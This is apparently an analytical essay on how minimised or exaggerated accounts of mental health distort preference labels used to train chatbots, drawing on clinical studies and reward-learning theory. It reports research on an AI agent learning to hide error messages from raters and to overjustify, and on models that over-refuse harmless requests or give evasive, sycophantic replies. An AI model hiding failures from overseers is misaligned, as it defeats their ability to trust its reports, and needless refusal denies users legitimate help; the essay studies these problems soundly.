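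In an experiment by Wu, fifty raters chose between pairs of answers and then explained some of their choices. Four times per rater, the screen showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Raters did not object in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised details of the rejected answer. They may have been inattentive or trusted the software over their own memory. Either way, a fluent written justification is poor evidence that the rater had a preference.

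The best-supported objection is that clear comparisons are largely unaffected, which Ghafouri and colleagues themselves consider plausible. In the three-day repeat test, people made the same choice 74% of the time if they had called one reply much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. Simpler judgements can be even more consistent. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and later gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

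Close calls still matter for training. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in reward, the smaller reward model reversed its ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps.

### Why emotional support is at the hard end

Ghafouri and colleagues list emotional support among the tasks for which raters may have no settled view. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she hasn't been able to face work since her mother died. One reply offers sympathy, and the other asks how she is sleeping and whether she has thought of suicide. The rater has to weigh warmth against safety for a stranger, has probably never considered the question before, and could defend either choice.

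Breaking the judgement into specific skills does not always make ratings reliable. *TherapyGym* (2026) used ratings of individual therapy skills to evaluate and train therapy chatbots. It dropped two skills, guided discovery and the application of cognitive behavioural techniques, because correlation or agreement between raters was 0.35 or lower. This made the reward easier to learn but left out two skills that matter in therapy.

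Raters may also share a bias about mental health. Li and colleagues found that prompts involving immediate physical danger received higher harm ratings than those involving psychological harm. If raters judge replies the same way, pooling their labels would preserve that ordering.

Inconsistent ratings are also harder to interpret in mental health. One PluriHarms pair asked about objects that people use to injure themselves, and one version added that the writer wanted to avoid the risks. Ghafouri's team expected that version to seem less harmful, and classed the 11% of raters who scored it more than 15 points higher for harm as inconsistent. But a clinician might take the added sentence as a hint that the writer is at risk, and worry more. Repeating a question has a similar weakness when the rater is the person in distress. Someone who finds a reply comforting at midnight and useless the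 next morning may have had a genuine preference both times, because their needs had changed.

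## How far people's accounts of their own mental health can be trusted

Even a careful rater can judge a chatbot's reply against a false history, because the rater sees only what the person typed. Psychiatrists and psychologists faced this problem long before chatbot developers did, and they still disagree about it. Some treat a patient's account as the best evidence available, while others want to check it before acting on it.

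### The case for believing people

Much of mental illness has no outward sign. A doctor can see that a man has lost weight or speaks slowly, but can learn that he feels worthless or hears his dead father at night only if he says so. The PHQ-9, a self-report questionnaire, asks how often nine problems, such as low mood and poor sleep, have bothered someone over the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3, for a total out of 27. Trials of drugs and talking therapies commonly measure outcomes with scales like this. The National Quality Forum, an American standards body, recommends the PHQ-9 for measuring clinical outcomes and performance, according to *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*.

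The same paper reports the results of the main test of the questionnaire's accuracy. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies in which people had both filled in the PHQ-9 and had a diagnostic interview. At a cut-off of 10 points, the questionnaire flagged 85% of the people whom a semi-structured interview diagnosed with major depression, and cleared 85% of the rest. In a practice where 100 of 1,000 patients have major depression, it would flag 85 of those 100 and 135 of the other 900. Only about 39% of the people it flagged would have the condition, although 98% of those it cleared would not. The 135 need not have exaggerated anything, because someone who is bereaved or physically ill can honestly score 10 without meeting the criteria for depression.

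The 85% figures measure how well people's answers to a nine-item questionnaire match the results of an interview. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks standard questions, can add others, and uses clinical judgement to decide whether a symptom is present (*Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, 2018). The questioning is better than the questionnaire's, but the interview is also a self-report, so a match between the two does not show that people's accounts are true.

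Doubting people also does harm. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to believe someone less than they should. It is one form of epistemic injustice, her term for a wrong done to someone as a knower. People with psychiatric diagnoses are especially exposed to testimonial injustice, because a sceptical listener can put almost anything they say down to the illness.

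Dorata, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, interviewed 12 people aged 18 to 26 who had recently had a mental health assessment in the UK. One woman said that assessors had called her self-harm superficial, and that she would refuse all future assessments. Another wanted someone to track her extreme loneliness, which mattered more to her than anything on the PHQ-9. A third said nobody had listened to her until a recent assessment, when the assessor simply asked her to tell him everything. The team recruited this small sample through charities' mailing lists and a social media post, so it doesn't show how common these experiences are. But the interviews suggest that disbelief can make later accounts worse, because people who expect to be dismissed stop giving them.

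Clinicians who disregard a patient's account also have little else to rely on. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes an experiment in which six actors feigned post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at a treatment facility. The clinicians did not detect them at first. Once they knew that some patients were faking, they correctly identified half of the actors but wrongly labelled a larger share of the genuine patients (57%) as fakes. Six actors is too few for a precise estimate, but the paper also cites a review of 12 studies that advised clinicians not to be certain whether a patient is telling the truth.

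### Why people understate or overstate distress

Those who urge caution point out that people often have good reasons to slant their accounts, and that some people cannot give an accurate one however hard they try. They can hold this view without thinking that patients are generally dishonest.

Participants interviewed by Dorata's team had learned that reporting high distress helped them get treatment, but that admitting they were at risk could get them detained. One young man answered 10 to nearly everything on a questionnaire because he thought a lower score would disqualify him from support. A young woman hid how bad things were, "lying through my teeth", because she expected staff to admit her to hospital if she told the truth.

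The same person can therefore exaggerate and minimise in one sitting. Someone who exaggerated by giving the top answer to the first eight questions of the PHQ-9, then hid thoughts of death or self-harm by answering "not at all" to the ninth, would score 24 out of 27 and appear severely depressed but not suicidal. Assuming that the patient overstates everything, or understates everything, would not correct that account. A raised score can still reflect what the person needs. Some participants exaggerated because they felt the form could not register their distress, and they wanted the assessor to understand it properly.

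People who fear losing their freedom mostly understate their symptoms. In *When AI Colludes*, the British psychiatrist Tahseen (2026) describes a patient who plays down psychotic symptoms to avoid detention under the Mental Health Act, the law that lets hospitals in England and Wales hold people against their will. People tend to exaggerate when they stand to gain something, as when a patient overstates distress to obtain a controlled drug. Sick pay, compensation and extra time in examinations can have the same effect. Tahseen offers her cases as illustrations from clinical practice and does not estimate how often they occur.

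Stigma usually leads to understatement too. A Black man in the UK interviews restrained himself so that the assessor would not think "that's how the blacks behave". A woman whose assessor did not share her ethnic background or sexual orientation left out things she had needed to say. Both were protecting themselves from a stranger's judgement, and neither stood to gain a service or avoid a hospital ward by doing so.

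People can also give distorted accounts without any motive to do so. A person in a manic episode may minimise their illness by sincerely reporting that they have never felt better. Someone with a persecutory delusion may describe their fear accurately but be wrong about the neighbours they blame for it. Tahseen adds that people who have spent years in institutions may describe their needs very differently from a standard questionnaire. This could bias their accounts in either direction.

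Depression tends to make people's accounts bleaker. Aaron Beck's cognitive model describes habits of thought such as expecting catastrophe, generalising from one setback and noticing only details that fit a gloomy conclusion. Someone who thinks this way, asked about the past fortnight, may remember the four bad days and forget the rest. Their answer then overstates how bad the fortnight was, though it may still be a fair guide to how they feel while answering. A clinician choosing a treatment would want to know both how the fortnight went and how the person feels now.

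People sometimes stop trying to answer accurately. Several participants in the UK study found the questionnaires boring, or could not turn a feeling into a number, and gave answers that did not reflect how they felt. These errors may partly average out, but errors caused by fear or the hope of a benefit mostly will not.

### What silence about suicide means

The most serious thing people leave out is suicidal thinking. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Of those who died, 59% had not expressed suicidal thoughts when someone assessed them earlier. Outside psychiatric services, the figure was nearly 80%. Results ranged from studies in which none of those who died had spoken of suicide to studies in which almost all had.

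The 60% overstates the share who lied, because it includes people who had nothing to hide when they were assessed. Suicidal thoughts can come and go over short periods, and the studies that followed people forward did so for nine years on average, so many who reported no suicidal thoughts at the start probably became suicidal much later.

Other people don't disclose suicidal thoughts because nobody asks about them. In Sweden, *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* examined the hospital and clinic records of people who later died by suicide. Staff had recorded some sign of suicidality in the last two years of life for only 24% of them. About a third had seen a doctor in these services in their final month, but most of those had no assessment of suicide risk. The lack of any recorded suicidality may therefore depend more on what the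 doctor asked or wrote down than on how candid the patient was.

The wording of the question matters as well. For *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, researchers asked 1,570 people whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves, and then asked everyone about specific thoughts. Of the 332 who had answered no, 11 went on to endorse "I should kill myself" and another 35 endorsed "maybe I should kill myself". That is 14% of the people whom a single question would have cleared. They may have hesitated over the word "seriously" rather than concealed anything. (Nearly four-fifths of the whole sample had answered yes, so the percentage would differ in the general public.)

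*Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* reports a survey of 14,322 adults, 719 of whom said they had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Of those 719, 348 (48%) had not disclosed the thoughts to others. The result is direct evidence that people conceal suicidal thoughts, but it also shows that some people will report on a questionnaire what they have kept from others. The survey could not count anyone who hid such thoughts on the questionnaire too, and a further 298 people declined to answer.

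People who report suicidal thoughts give a clinician more information than people who don't. In McHugh and colleagues' pooled figures, expressing such thoughts roughly triples the estimated odds of later suicide, while not expressing them lowers the odds by only about 30%. Both figures are consistent with believing people who say they are suicidal and remaining watchful with people who say they are not.

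Even so, only 1.7% of those who expressed suicidal thoughts in the follow-up studies died by suicide. The others had reported a thought, not predicted a suicide, so the low figure doesn't mean they exaggerated. Clinicians have no formula that clearly predicts suicide better. McHugh and colleagues found similar accuracy in psychiatric settings when they compared their results with earlier reviews of suicide risk scales and of statistical models that combine many risk factors. Poor prediction of suicide is therefore a weak reason to prefer a professional's judgement to a patient's own account.

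### How validity tests work

Most of the numbers in the debate about exaggeration come from symptom validity tests, which check for implausible answers by asking about complaints that real patients seldom have. One of the best known, the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS), has 75 yes-or-no questions about rare, extreme or odd symptoms. A genuine patient may say yes to a few of them. Clinicians usually treat a score above 16 as a sign of over-reporting, but *Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests* notes that this cut-off flags too many honest people, and also tries a stricter one of 19.

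To check such a test, researchers often ask healthy people to answer honestly and then to pretend. In *The detection of malingering in whiplash-related injuries*, volunteers pretended to have symptoms after a whiplash accident. The SIMS caught 80% of the pretenders and cleared everyone asked to answer honestly. A newer questionnaire, which disguises its purpose by mixing real symptoms with bogus ones, caught 90%. But honest healthy people are easy to clear because they have few symptoms to report. In a study of 120 neurological patients, some with dementia or Parkinson's disease, 12% scored above 16 on the SIMS.

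Performance validity tests check effort on mental tasks rather than descriptions of symptoms. A typical test shows a series of pictures or words, then asks which of two items the person saw before. It looks hard, but most people with real memory problems pass it. On a 50-item test, someone who is guessing gets about 25 right and scores 17 or lower less than 2% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knew the right answers and avoided them. However, few people score that low. The usual pass marks are well above chance, and a failing score near or above chance has many more possible explanations.

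*Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) pooled 47 studies of such tests in ordinary clinical care, with 6,484 patients. It excluded court cases and patients with dementia or intellectual disabilities. Overall, 16% of patients failed. The rates by setting also exclude two other groups in which false alarms were likely.

| Setting | Studies | Patients | Share who failed |
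|---|---|---|---|
| Private practice | 2 | 364 | 27% |
| Epilepsy clinics | 7 | 824 | 19% |
| Mental health institutions | 6 | 1,577 | 15% |
| Rehabilitation clinics | 4 | 293 | 13% |
| Medical hospitals | 25 | 3,057 | 12% |

The figure for private practice is based largely on one study of mild head injury, which did not report whether patients stood to gain from a poor result.

These rates concern memory and attention, and a patient could try hard on a memory test while overstating low mood. But the available figures for symptom reports are similar. In *The effects of symptom overreporting on PTSD treatment outcome*, with a high cut-off, 14.1% of patients seeking treatment over-reported on the SIMS. In *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*, 6 of 45 prisoners (13%) scored above 16.

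People exaggerate symptoms more often when money is at stake. Darzi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, reviewed 44 studies of people whom insurers, employers or other third parties had sent for assessment. Estimates of exaggeration ranged from 17% to 67%. Two-thirds of the groups consisted of people with brain injuries and about a quarter of people with chronic pain, so the range should not be applied to depression or anxiety. The review's conclusion that almost half of women and a third of men may exaggerate is also weakly supported, because it comes from comparing studies that had more women with studies that had fewer, which does not give the rate for each sex within the studies.

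The share of people judged to have given non-credible results depends heavily on how many tests they must fail. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation* reports a range of 15% to 49% among adults being assessed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) when one failed test was enough, and 9% to 19% when researchers required several failures.

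### Why a failed test does not prove lying

Roor and colleagues cite typical figures for a well-researched performance test. It catches 69% of invalid performances and wrongly fails up to 10% of valid ones. If a share b of patients perform invalidly, the share who fail will be

0.69b + 0.10(1 − b)

For this to equal 16%, b has to be about 10%. In every 100 patients, the test would then catch 7 invalid performers and wrongly fail 9 others, so fewer than half of the failures would be real. In a compensation setting where 30% of people perform invalidly, about three-quarters of failures on the same test would be real. With a second independent test and a base rate of 10%, about 84% of the people who failed both would be performing invalidly.

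Roor and colleagues also found that 10% of patients failed in the four studies that excluded those who might gain from a poor result, compared with 16% in the others. By the same formula, false alarms alone could produce a rate of 10%. Some tests have fewer false alarms than this, so the true rate of invalid performance in those four studies need not be zero, but it may be very low. These results give little reason to suspect ordinary patients with nothing to gain.

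Someone who produces an invalid result isn't necessarily being dishonest. In one study that Roor and colleagues examined, 72% of patients with schizophrenia-type illnesses failed, and failure was correlated with symptom severity. In another, 14 of 21 Portuguese patients with mild cognitive impairment failed, most of whom had less than six years of schooling. It is implausible that two-thirds of these elderly patients were faking.

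Over-reporting on symptom questionnaires has other innocent explanations. *Noncredible Complaints and Symptom Validity in Patients With Chronic Pain* lists inattention, misinformation and a general tendency towards negative feelings, and notes that education also affects how many implausible symptoms people endorse. *Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests*, a study of hospital patients, points to alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. A person who cannot tell dread from nausea may endorse a strange symptom because it is the closest match on the questionnaire.

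The results for PTSD treatment also count against assuming that over-reporters are frauds. Over-reporters improved about as much as other patients, with large effects, and their over-reporting fell during treatment. About a third of them, 5% of the whole sample, were still over-reporting at the end. The researchers suspected that these patients might be malingering, though they too had improved considerably. The researchers could not tell whether they were, because they had not gathered independent evidence about patients' traumas or what patients stood to gain. Turning away everyone who failed the test would have denied treatment to many people who benefited from it.

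People's reliability may depend more on the setting than on their diagnosis. Roor and colleagues found that 33% of patients with functional seizures, which resemble epileptic seizures but lack their electrical cause, failed performance tests in clinics. In the research sample of *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures*, average failure rates were between 2% and 8% across all groups, including people with functional seizures and healthy volunteers. The two samples differed in other ways, such as who agreed to take part. Still, research volunteers usually have no claim or treatment decision that depends on the result, and the gap is a reason not to treat unreliability as a trait of people with a given diagnosis.

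### Whether people are more frank with machines

If fear of judgement makes people hold back, they might be franker with a machine than with a person. *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* (de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas, 2020) cites initial evidence that people are more open about their mental health with a virtual interviewer, an animated character on a screen, than with a human clinician or in an anonymous online survey. In a well-known experiment led by Lucas and published in 2014, all participants spoke to a virtual interviewer, but some believed that a person was controlling it and others that it ran automatically. Those who believed it ran automatically reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed sadness more intensely.

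These results concern willingness to open up, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Someone who feels free to speak may stop playing down their symptoms, but a person with mania or severe depression could feel less embarrassed and still give an equally distorted account. Comfort is different from both. In the 2020 experiment, 128 people went through a staged snub on a social media site. Half then discussed it with a sympathetic chatbot called Rose, while the others received only acknowledgements of what they wrote. Rose's group reported better mood afterwards, but the experiment did not test whether they had been more truthful.

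Schick, Feine and colleagues (2022) tested candour more directly in *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment*. They asked 146 young adults in Germany, mostly students, the same questions about distress and alcohol on paper, in a web form and through a chatbot, in varying order. They expected the chatbot to make people present themselves in a better light, because it would feel more like talking to someone. Half of the participants believed that the team would review their answers at once and might follow them up.

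The chatbot felt more like a social presence, but people's answers barely changed. Average distress, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 19.4 on paper, 19.8 in the web form and 19.7 with the chatbot. Alcohol scores were 3.42, 3.40 and 3.43. Expecting an immediate review made no difference to how the three methods compared. The only clear difference was that the chatbot took more effort. People needed an average of 265 seconds to finish with it, compared with 185 on paper and 129 online, and they found it more difficult than paper.

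This null result has limits. Participants had only about a minute between versions, so they could remember and repeat their earlier answers. To address this, the team compared only the first version each person completed. They again found no differences, but this left about 49 people per method, too few to detect a small effect. The participants were also only moderately distressed, and the chatbot asked fixed questions and could otherwise handle little more than greetings.

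According to Schick and colleagues, some earlier studies found that people described themselves less flatteringly to chatbots than to human interviewers, while others found the opposite. In some experiments, chatbots that conversed more fluently or looked more human drew more socially desirable answers to sensitive questions than ordinary questionnaires did, but plainer chatbots did not. Chatbots built on large language models are far more fluent than the one in the German experiment, so its null result may not apply to them. People might be less candid with them than on a plain form, or more candid because they feel that nobody is judging them.

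People's answers may depend as much on what they expect to happen afterwards as on who is asking. One participant in Dorata and colleagues' study said that people asked face to face about self-harm would obviously say no, because they did not want to end up in an emergency department. Some participants preferred the telephone because it felt anonymous and they could hang up, but others found it cold and opened up only when they could see the assessor's face. In the German experiment, the worst consequence of an honest answer was a conversation with the research team. A patient who thinks a chatbot will pass her answers to hospital staff has much the same reason to hide a suicide plan from it as from a nurse. Someone typing at home has less reason to hide one, unless they expect the chatbot to end the conversation or alert somebody.

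## How minimised or exaggerated accounts become training labels

Psychiatrists call it collusion when a clinician accepts a patient's unreliable account without checking it against other sources. They treat it as the clinician's error, whether or not the patient was being honest. Tahseen argues in *When AI Colludes* that developers who train chatbots on human feedback risk something similar. Raters can't check an account as a clinician can, by telephoning the patient's family or reading the notes from the patient's last admission.

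### Tahseen's argument

Tahseen defines collusion in AI systems as "the structural reinforcement of user input as ground truth" under three conditions: nobody has assessed the source's clinical reliability, training or product design rewards agreement with the source, and no mechanism checks what the source says against other evidence. She thinks preference training and live use routinely meet all three.

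She finds the argument weakest for pretraining, when a model learns from web pages, books and code. That text includes distorted accounts, but also textbooks and journal articles that correct them, and training at this stage doesn't reward the model for agreeing with anyone. Her concern here is who writes the text, because people with severe depression, for example, often withdraw and may contribute less to the public web. She offers this as a hypothesis that nobody has quantified in any particular corpus. The argument is strongest for preference data, where developers train the model towards answers that people approve of, and for live use, where long conversations and stored memories of a user can make a chatbot more agreeable.

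Tahseen calls the analogy structural because, she concedes, a chatbot differs from a clinician in several ways. It has no intentions and none of the emotional reactions to a patient that can draw a therapist into colluding. Millions of unidentified users take the patient's role. Data curators and labelers share the clinician's role, but none of them owes a professional duty to a particular person.

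The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Nobody appears to have audited a preference dataset for minimised or exaggerated accounts, so the share of labels they affect is unknown. The abstract of Tahseen's preprint claimed that systems optimised for approval "collude with distorted input by default", but the published version limits the claim to the three conditions.

The third condition is the easiest to dispute, because it requires that there be no corroboration. Tahseen herself lists live monitoring and adversarial testing among the safeguards developers already use. It is easier to defend the weaker condition that these safeguards aren't designed around the circumstances in which people misreport their own state.

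### A message that hides depression

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fine, just tired." The chatbot drafts two replies. One offers light reassurance and suggests an early night, while the other also gently asks how the past few weeks have been. The user or a paid rater picks one, but the resulting label does not record whether the user was really fine.

In an invented example, 90% of the users who send this message are fine and 10% are hiding serious depression. Both groups usually prefer reassurance, and those hiding depression prefer it more strongly.

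| | Users who are fine (90%) | Users hiding depression (10%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer reassurance, labels as given | 70% | 90% | 72% |
| Prefer reassurance, hidden group's labels corrected | 70% | 5% | 63.5% |
| Average benefit of asking instead | −1 | +20 | +1.1 |

A reward model trained on the labels as given would score reassurance 0.94 points above the question. If the developer could somehow correct the labels of the users who are hiding depression, so that only 5% of them favoured reassurance, the gap would shrink to 0.55 points, but reassurance would still score higher. Even if all of those users chose the question, reassurance would still be preferred overall by 63 to 37.

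The result changes if the developer counts how much each reply helps. Suppose the question harms a user who is fine by 1 unit, through a moment's irritation, and benefits a user who is hiding depression by 20 units on average, because some of them will answer truthfully and get help. Asking then gives a net benefit of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 units per user. A comparison label records which reply won but not how much the choice mattered.

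With these stakes, asking is worthwhile if more than 1 in 21 senders (4.8%) is hiding depression, but a vote with corrected labels would favour asking only if more than 31% were. Between those two figures, accurate labels still train the model to give the worse reply. This conclusion depends on the assumed benefit. If asking helped the hidden group by less than 9 units, the majority would be right to leave the question out.

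*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a more general reason to ask. It proves that a system that never asks for clarification keeps making errors in proportion to the number of ambiguous requests, however long it runs. If the system asks k well-chosen questions with m possible answers each, its chance of error on an ambiguous request falls to at most 1/mᵏ, so three yes-or-no questions reduce it to at most 1 in 8. But the answers have to narrow down the possibilities, and someone hiding depression may answer "no" to all three questions.

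### Why comparisons lose the stakes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's feedback but never reaches the reward model. The user's real state is an example. They imagine an assistant for college applicants whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who needed the grant. In the message about tiredness, the hidden context is the user's concealed depression rather than income.

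Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward models rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. With only two replies, this is a majority vote. The result matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but here hidden context changes the value of the question far more than the value of reassurance. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

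Their analysis assumes that people choose what is better for them in their circumstances. The corrected labels fit this assumption, so the loss of information about stakes is separate from any mistakes the hidden group makes in choosing.

Asking people to rate how much a reply helped may not solve the problem. In theory, a model fitted to numerical ratings of benefit recovers the average, but people who hide their depression may also misjudge or misreport how much a reply helped. Weighting feedback by intensity would also give the most influence to whoever claimed the strongest reaction, which would reward exaggeration. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

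The loss can be large in the worst case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that users choose between answers according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own. A parameter β sets how decisively they choose. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best possible average benefit exceeds the achieved average by a factor of at least

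(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. The factor is then about 2.5, which means that in the worst case the method achieves only about two-fifths of the possible benefit. Standard RLHF and DPO can do much worse when training also keeps the model close to its starting point. These bounds describe the least favourable populations and don't estimate how much benefit real chatbots lose.

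Siththaranjan's team also proposes detecting hidden context by training the reward model to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% when it learned from both. The drop was a correct sign of hidden context, in this case which criterion the raters had used. However, the method relies on disagreement between labels. In the invented example, users who are hiding depression mostly choose the same answers as the majority, so their labels give little sign of hidden context.

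### Using the earlier conversation

A developer might try to separate the two groups by looking at more of the conversation. In a theoretical paper, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) describe the problem as state aliasing, where two histories can end in the same message but point to different hidden states. A reward model that scores only the latest message has to give both the same score. They analyse reward models that instead keep a running estimate of the hidden state and update it by Bayes' rule.

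Suppose the user who says he is fine mentioned last week that he had stopped seeing friends. If such remarks are five times as common among people hiding depression as among other people, the probability that he is hiding it rises from 10% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%.

This helps only if the labels are right. Among users with that history, 77% of the labels as given favour reassurance, up from 72%, because more of these users are hiding depression and want to be left alone. The reward model would learn to favour reassurance more strongly for the people most likely to need the question. If the labels were corrected, 53% would favour the question.

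The estimate of the hidden state also has to be accurate. Zolnouri and Cayci show that collecting more comparisons reduces some of the error in the learned rewards, but not the error caused by a wrong model of how hidden states change and affect what is observed. Their guarantees hold under strict mathematical conditions, and their experiments use synthetic data.

### What a paid rater has to guess

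Users at least know something about their own state, whereas a paid rater has to guess it from the transcript. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses feedback from people who see only part of what happened. It assumes a rater forms a belief about the unseen part and judges each answer by its average value under that belief. Standard RLHF does not account for this guesswork and trains the model to do whatever looks good to the rater.

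In Lang and colleagues' first example, an AI agent installs software and can hide its error messages. A rater who sees a clean log has to guess whether an installation failed silently. If the rater rarely suspects this, training teaches the agent to hide errors, which they call deceptive inflation. In another example, the rater is too suspicious of a short log, so the agent learns to produce a long one that the rater would rather not read. They call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to make a good impression. Under their assumptions, if training on such feedback settles on a policy worse than the best available one, that policy must show at least one of these faults.

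A chatbot that never asks about depression also leaves a clean transcript. With the invented stakes from before, a rater who believes that only 3% of people who say they are fine are hiding depression expects the question to lose 0.37 units on average, and will tend to prefer reassurance. A rater who believes the true figure of 10% expects it to gain 1.1 units and will tend to prefer asking, without knowing which users are hiding anything. Raters can therefore give useful labels despite their limited view, if they know roughly how common concealment is and weigh the stakes themselves. (On that point they may do better than users, who have no reason to consider anyone else's stakes.)

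The theorem doesn't transfer directly to mental health, because it assumes that the AI has full information and only the rater doesn't. A chatbot given the message "I'm fine, just tired" has no more information than the rater, and it can't conceal a depression it hasn't detected. Lang and colleagues describe the work on hidden context as complementary to theirs, since it covers cases where the learning system lacks information. When a rater labels a minimised account, both the rater and the system lack information.

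Lang and colleagues also show that knowing exactly what raters believe may not be enough. If two situations always look identical to raters, their choices can reveal only a reply's average value across both. No amount of this feedback will show how much the question is worth to the users who are hiding depression.

### Strong words and crisis referrals

Exaggeration can enter the labels through users or raters. Someone who overstates their distress to get a letter requesting extra exam time will probably give a thumbs-up to a reply that contains the letter, which teaches the model to accept such accounts. A rater who reads an alarming message is more likely to worry about missing a real emergency and to reward the reply that refers the person to a crisis line.

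Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of the people who write "I can't go on like this" are in danger. Raters see only those words, and 85% of the time they prefer a crisis referral to a reply that continues the conversation. If a referral helps a person in danger by 20 units and harms anyone else by 1, its average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, so the raters are right to prefer it.

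Now suppose more people use the phrase for ordinary frustration, or because they fear milder words will be ignored, until only 2% of those who write it are in danger. A referral now loses 0.58 units on average. The raters see the same words as before and still choose the referral 85% of the time, because the dataset doesn't record what happened afterwards. The model learns to over-escalate for everyone who uses the phrase. This resembles overjustification, since the referral shows the rater that the chatbot took the danger seriously but leaves users worse off on average.

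It is unclear how much harm unnecessary crisis referrals do. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about chatbot refusals, including replies that redirect the conversation. Participants rated the psychological impact of example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to the midpoint of 4, though individual ratings varied widely. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where most of the experiences described are bad, and the survey did not isolate unnecessary crisis referrals.

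Developers have seen models over-escalate, though the documented causes are in how they collected labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the chatbot, then picked the more harmful of two replies. The model could learn from their labels what to avoid, but the labels gave no examples of a skilled answer to a difficult message, and a flat refusal was probably enough to score well. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), attributes evasive replies to crowdworkers who rewarded them. It also reports that revising the model's written principles to discourage over-reactive responses seemed to help.

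A model can also over-escalate because it reacts to single words. Lambert describes models released in 2023 that refused harmless requests containing words such as "kill", but he warns against attributing such failures to the training method itself. None of these cases involves people who exaggerated their distress, so it remains plausible but undemonstrated that exaggerated accounts teach models to over-escalate.

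Current models also seem to respond too weakly in many real crises. For *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations to test how models handle suicide and self-harm. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% on offering resources the person could act on and 46.0% on de-escalation. These scores are evidence against the idea that training has taught most models to refer everyone who sounds distressed, although a test of crisis handling cannot show how often a model refers people who don't need a referral.

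Some designers choose to over-escalate. In the clinician-led rules of *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a crisis signal counts as present whenever the system cannot determine whether there is one. A question about medication quantities puts the exchange in the highest tier, and the reply to a message indicating a crisis must name a recognised crisis resource. If missing a crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this caution is justified when more than 1 in 21 of the affected users is in danger. Unlike a set of votes, the rules make explicit which error their designers would rather make. But they offer less protection against minimisation, because a message like "I'm fine, just tired" contains no crisis signal, and an exchange without one can never reach the highest tier.

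### Whether collusion is only a new name for sycophancy

One objection to Tahseen's argument is that it only describes sycophancy in psychiatric terms. Tahseen partly agrees, and calls collusion a clinically informed redescription of known technical problems. She claims to add attention to the reliability of the input.

As she uses the term, sycophancy means agreeing with a user against the system's own evidence. A chatbot that receives the message "I'm fine, just tired" may have no contrary evidence, so it can offer reassurance in good faith without being sycophantic. Retraining it to contradict false claims would not help, because it has no evidence that this claim is false. Connecting it to medical textbooks would not help either, because they do not contain information about whether this particular man is depressed.

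The minimisation case does count as sycophancy under a broader definition that includes validating users at the expense of their interests. The unnecessary crisis referral still doesn't, because it may please nobody except the rater. It also meets Tahseen's own second condition, a reward for agreement, only if "agreement" means treating the user's words as literally true, whatever the user wants to hear.

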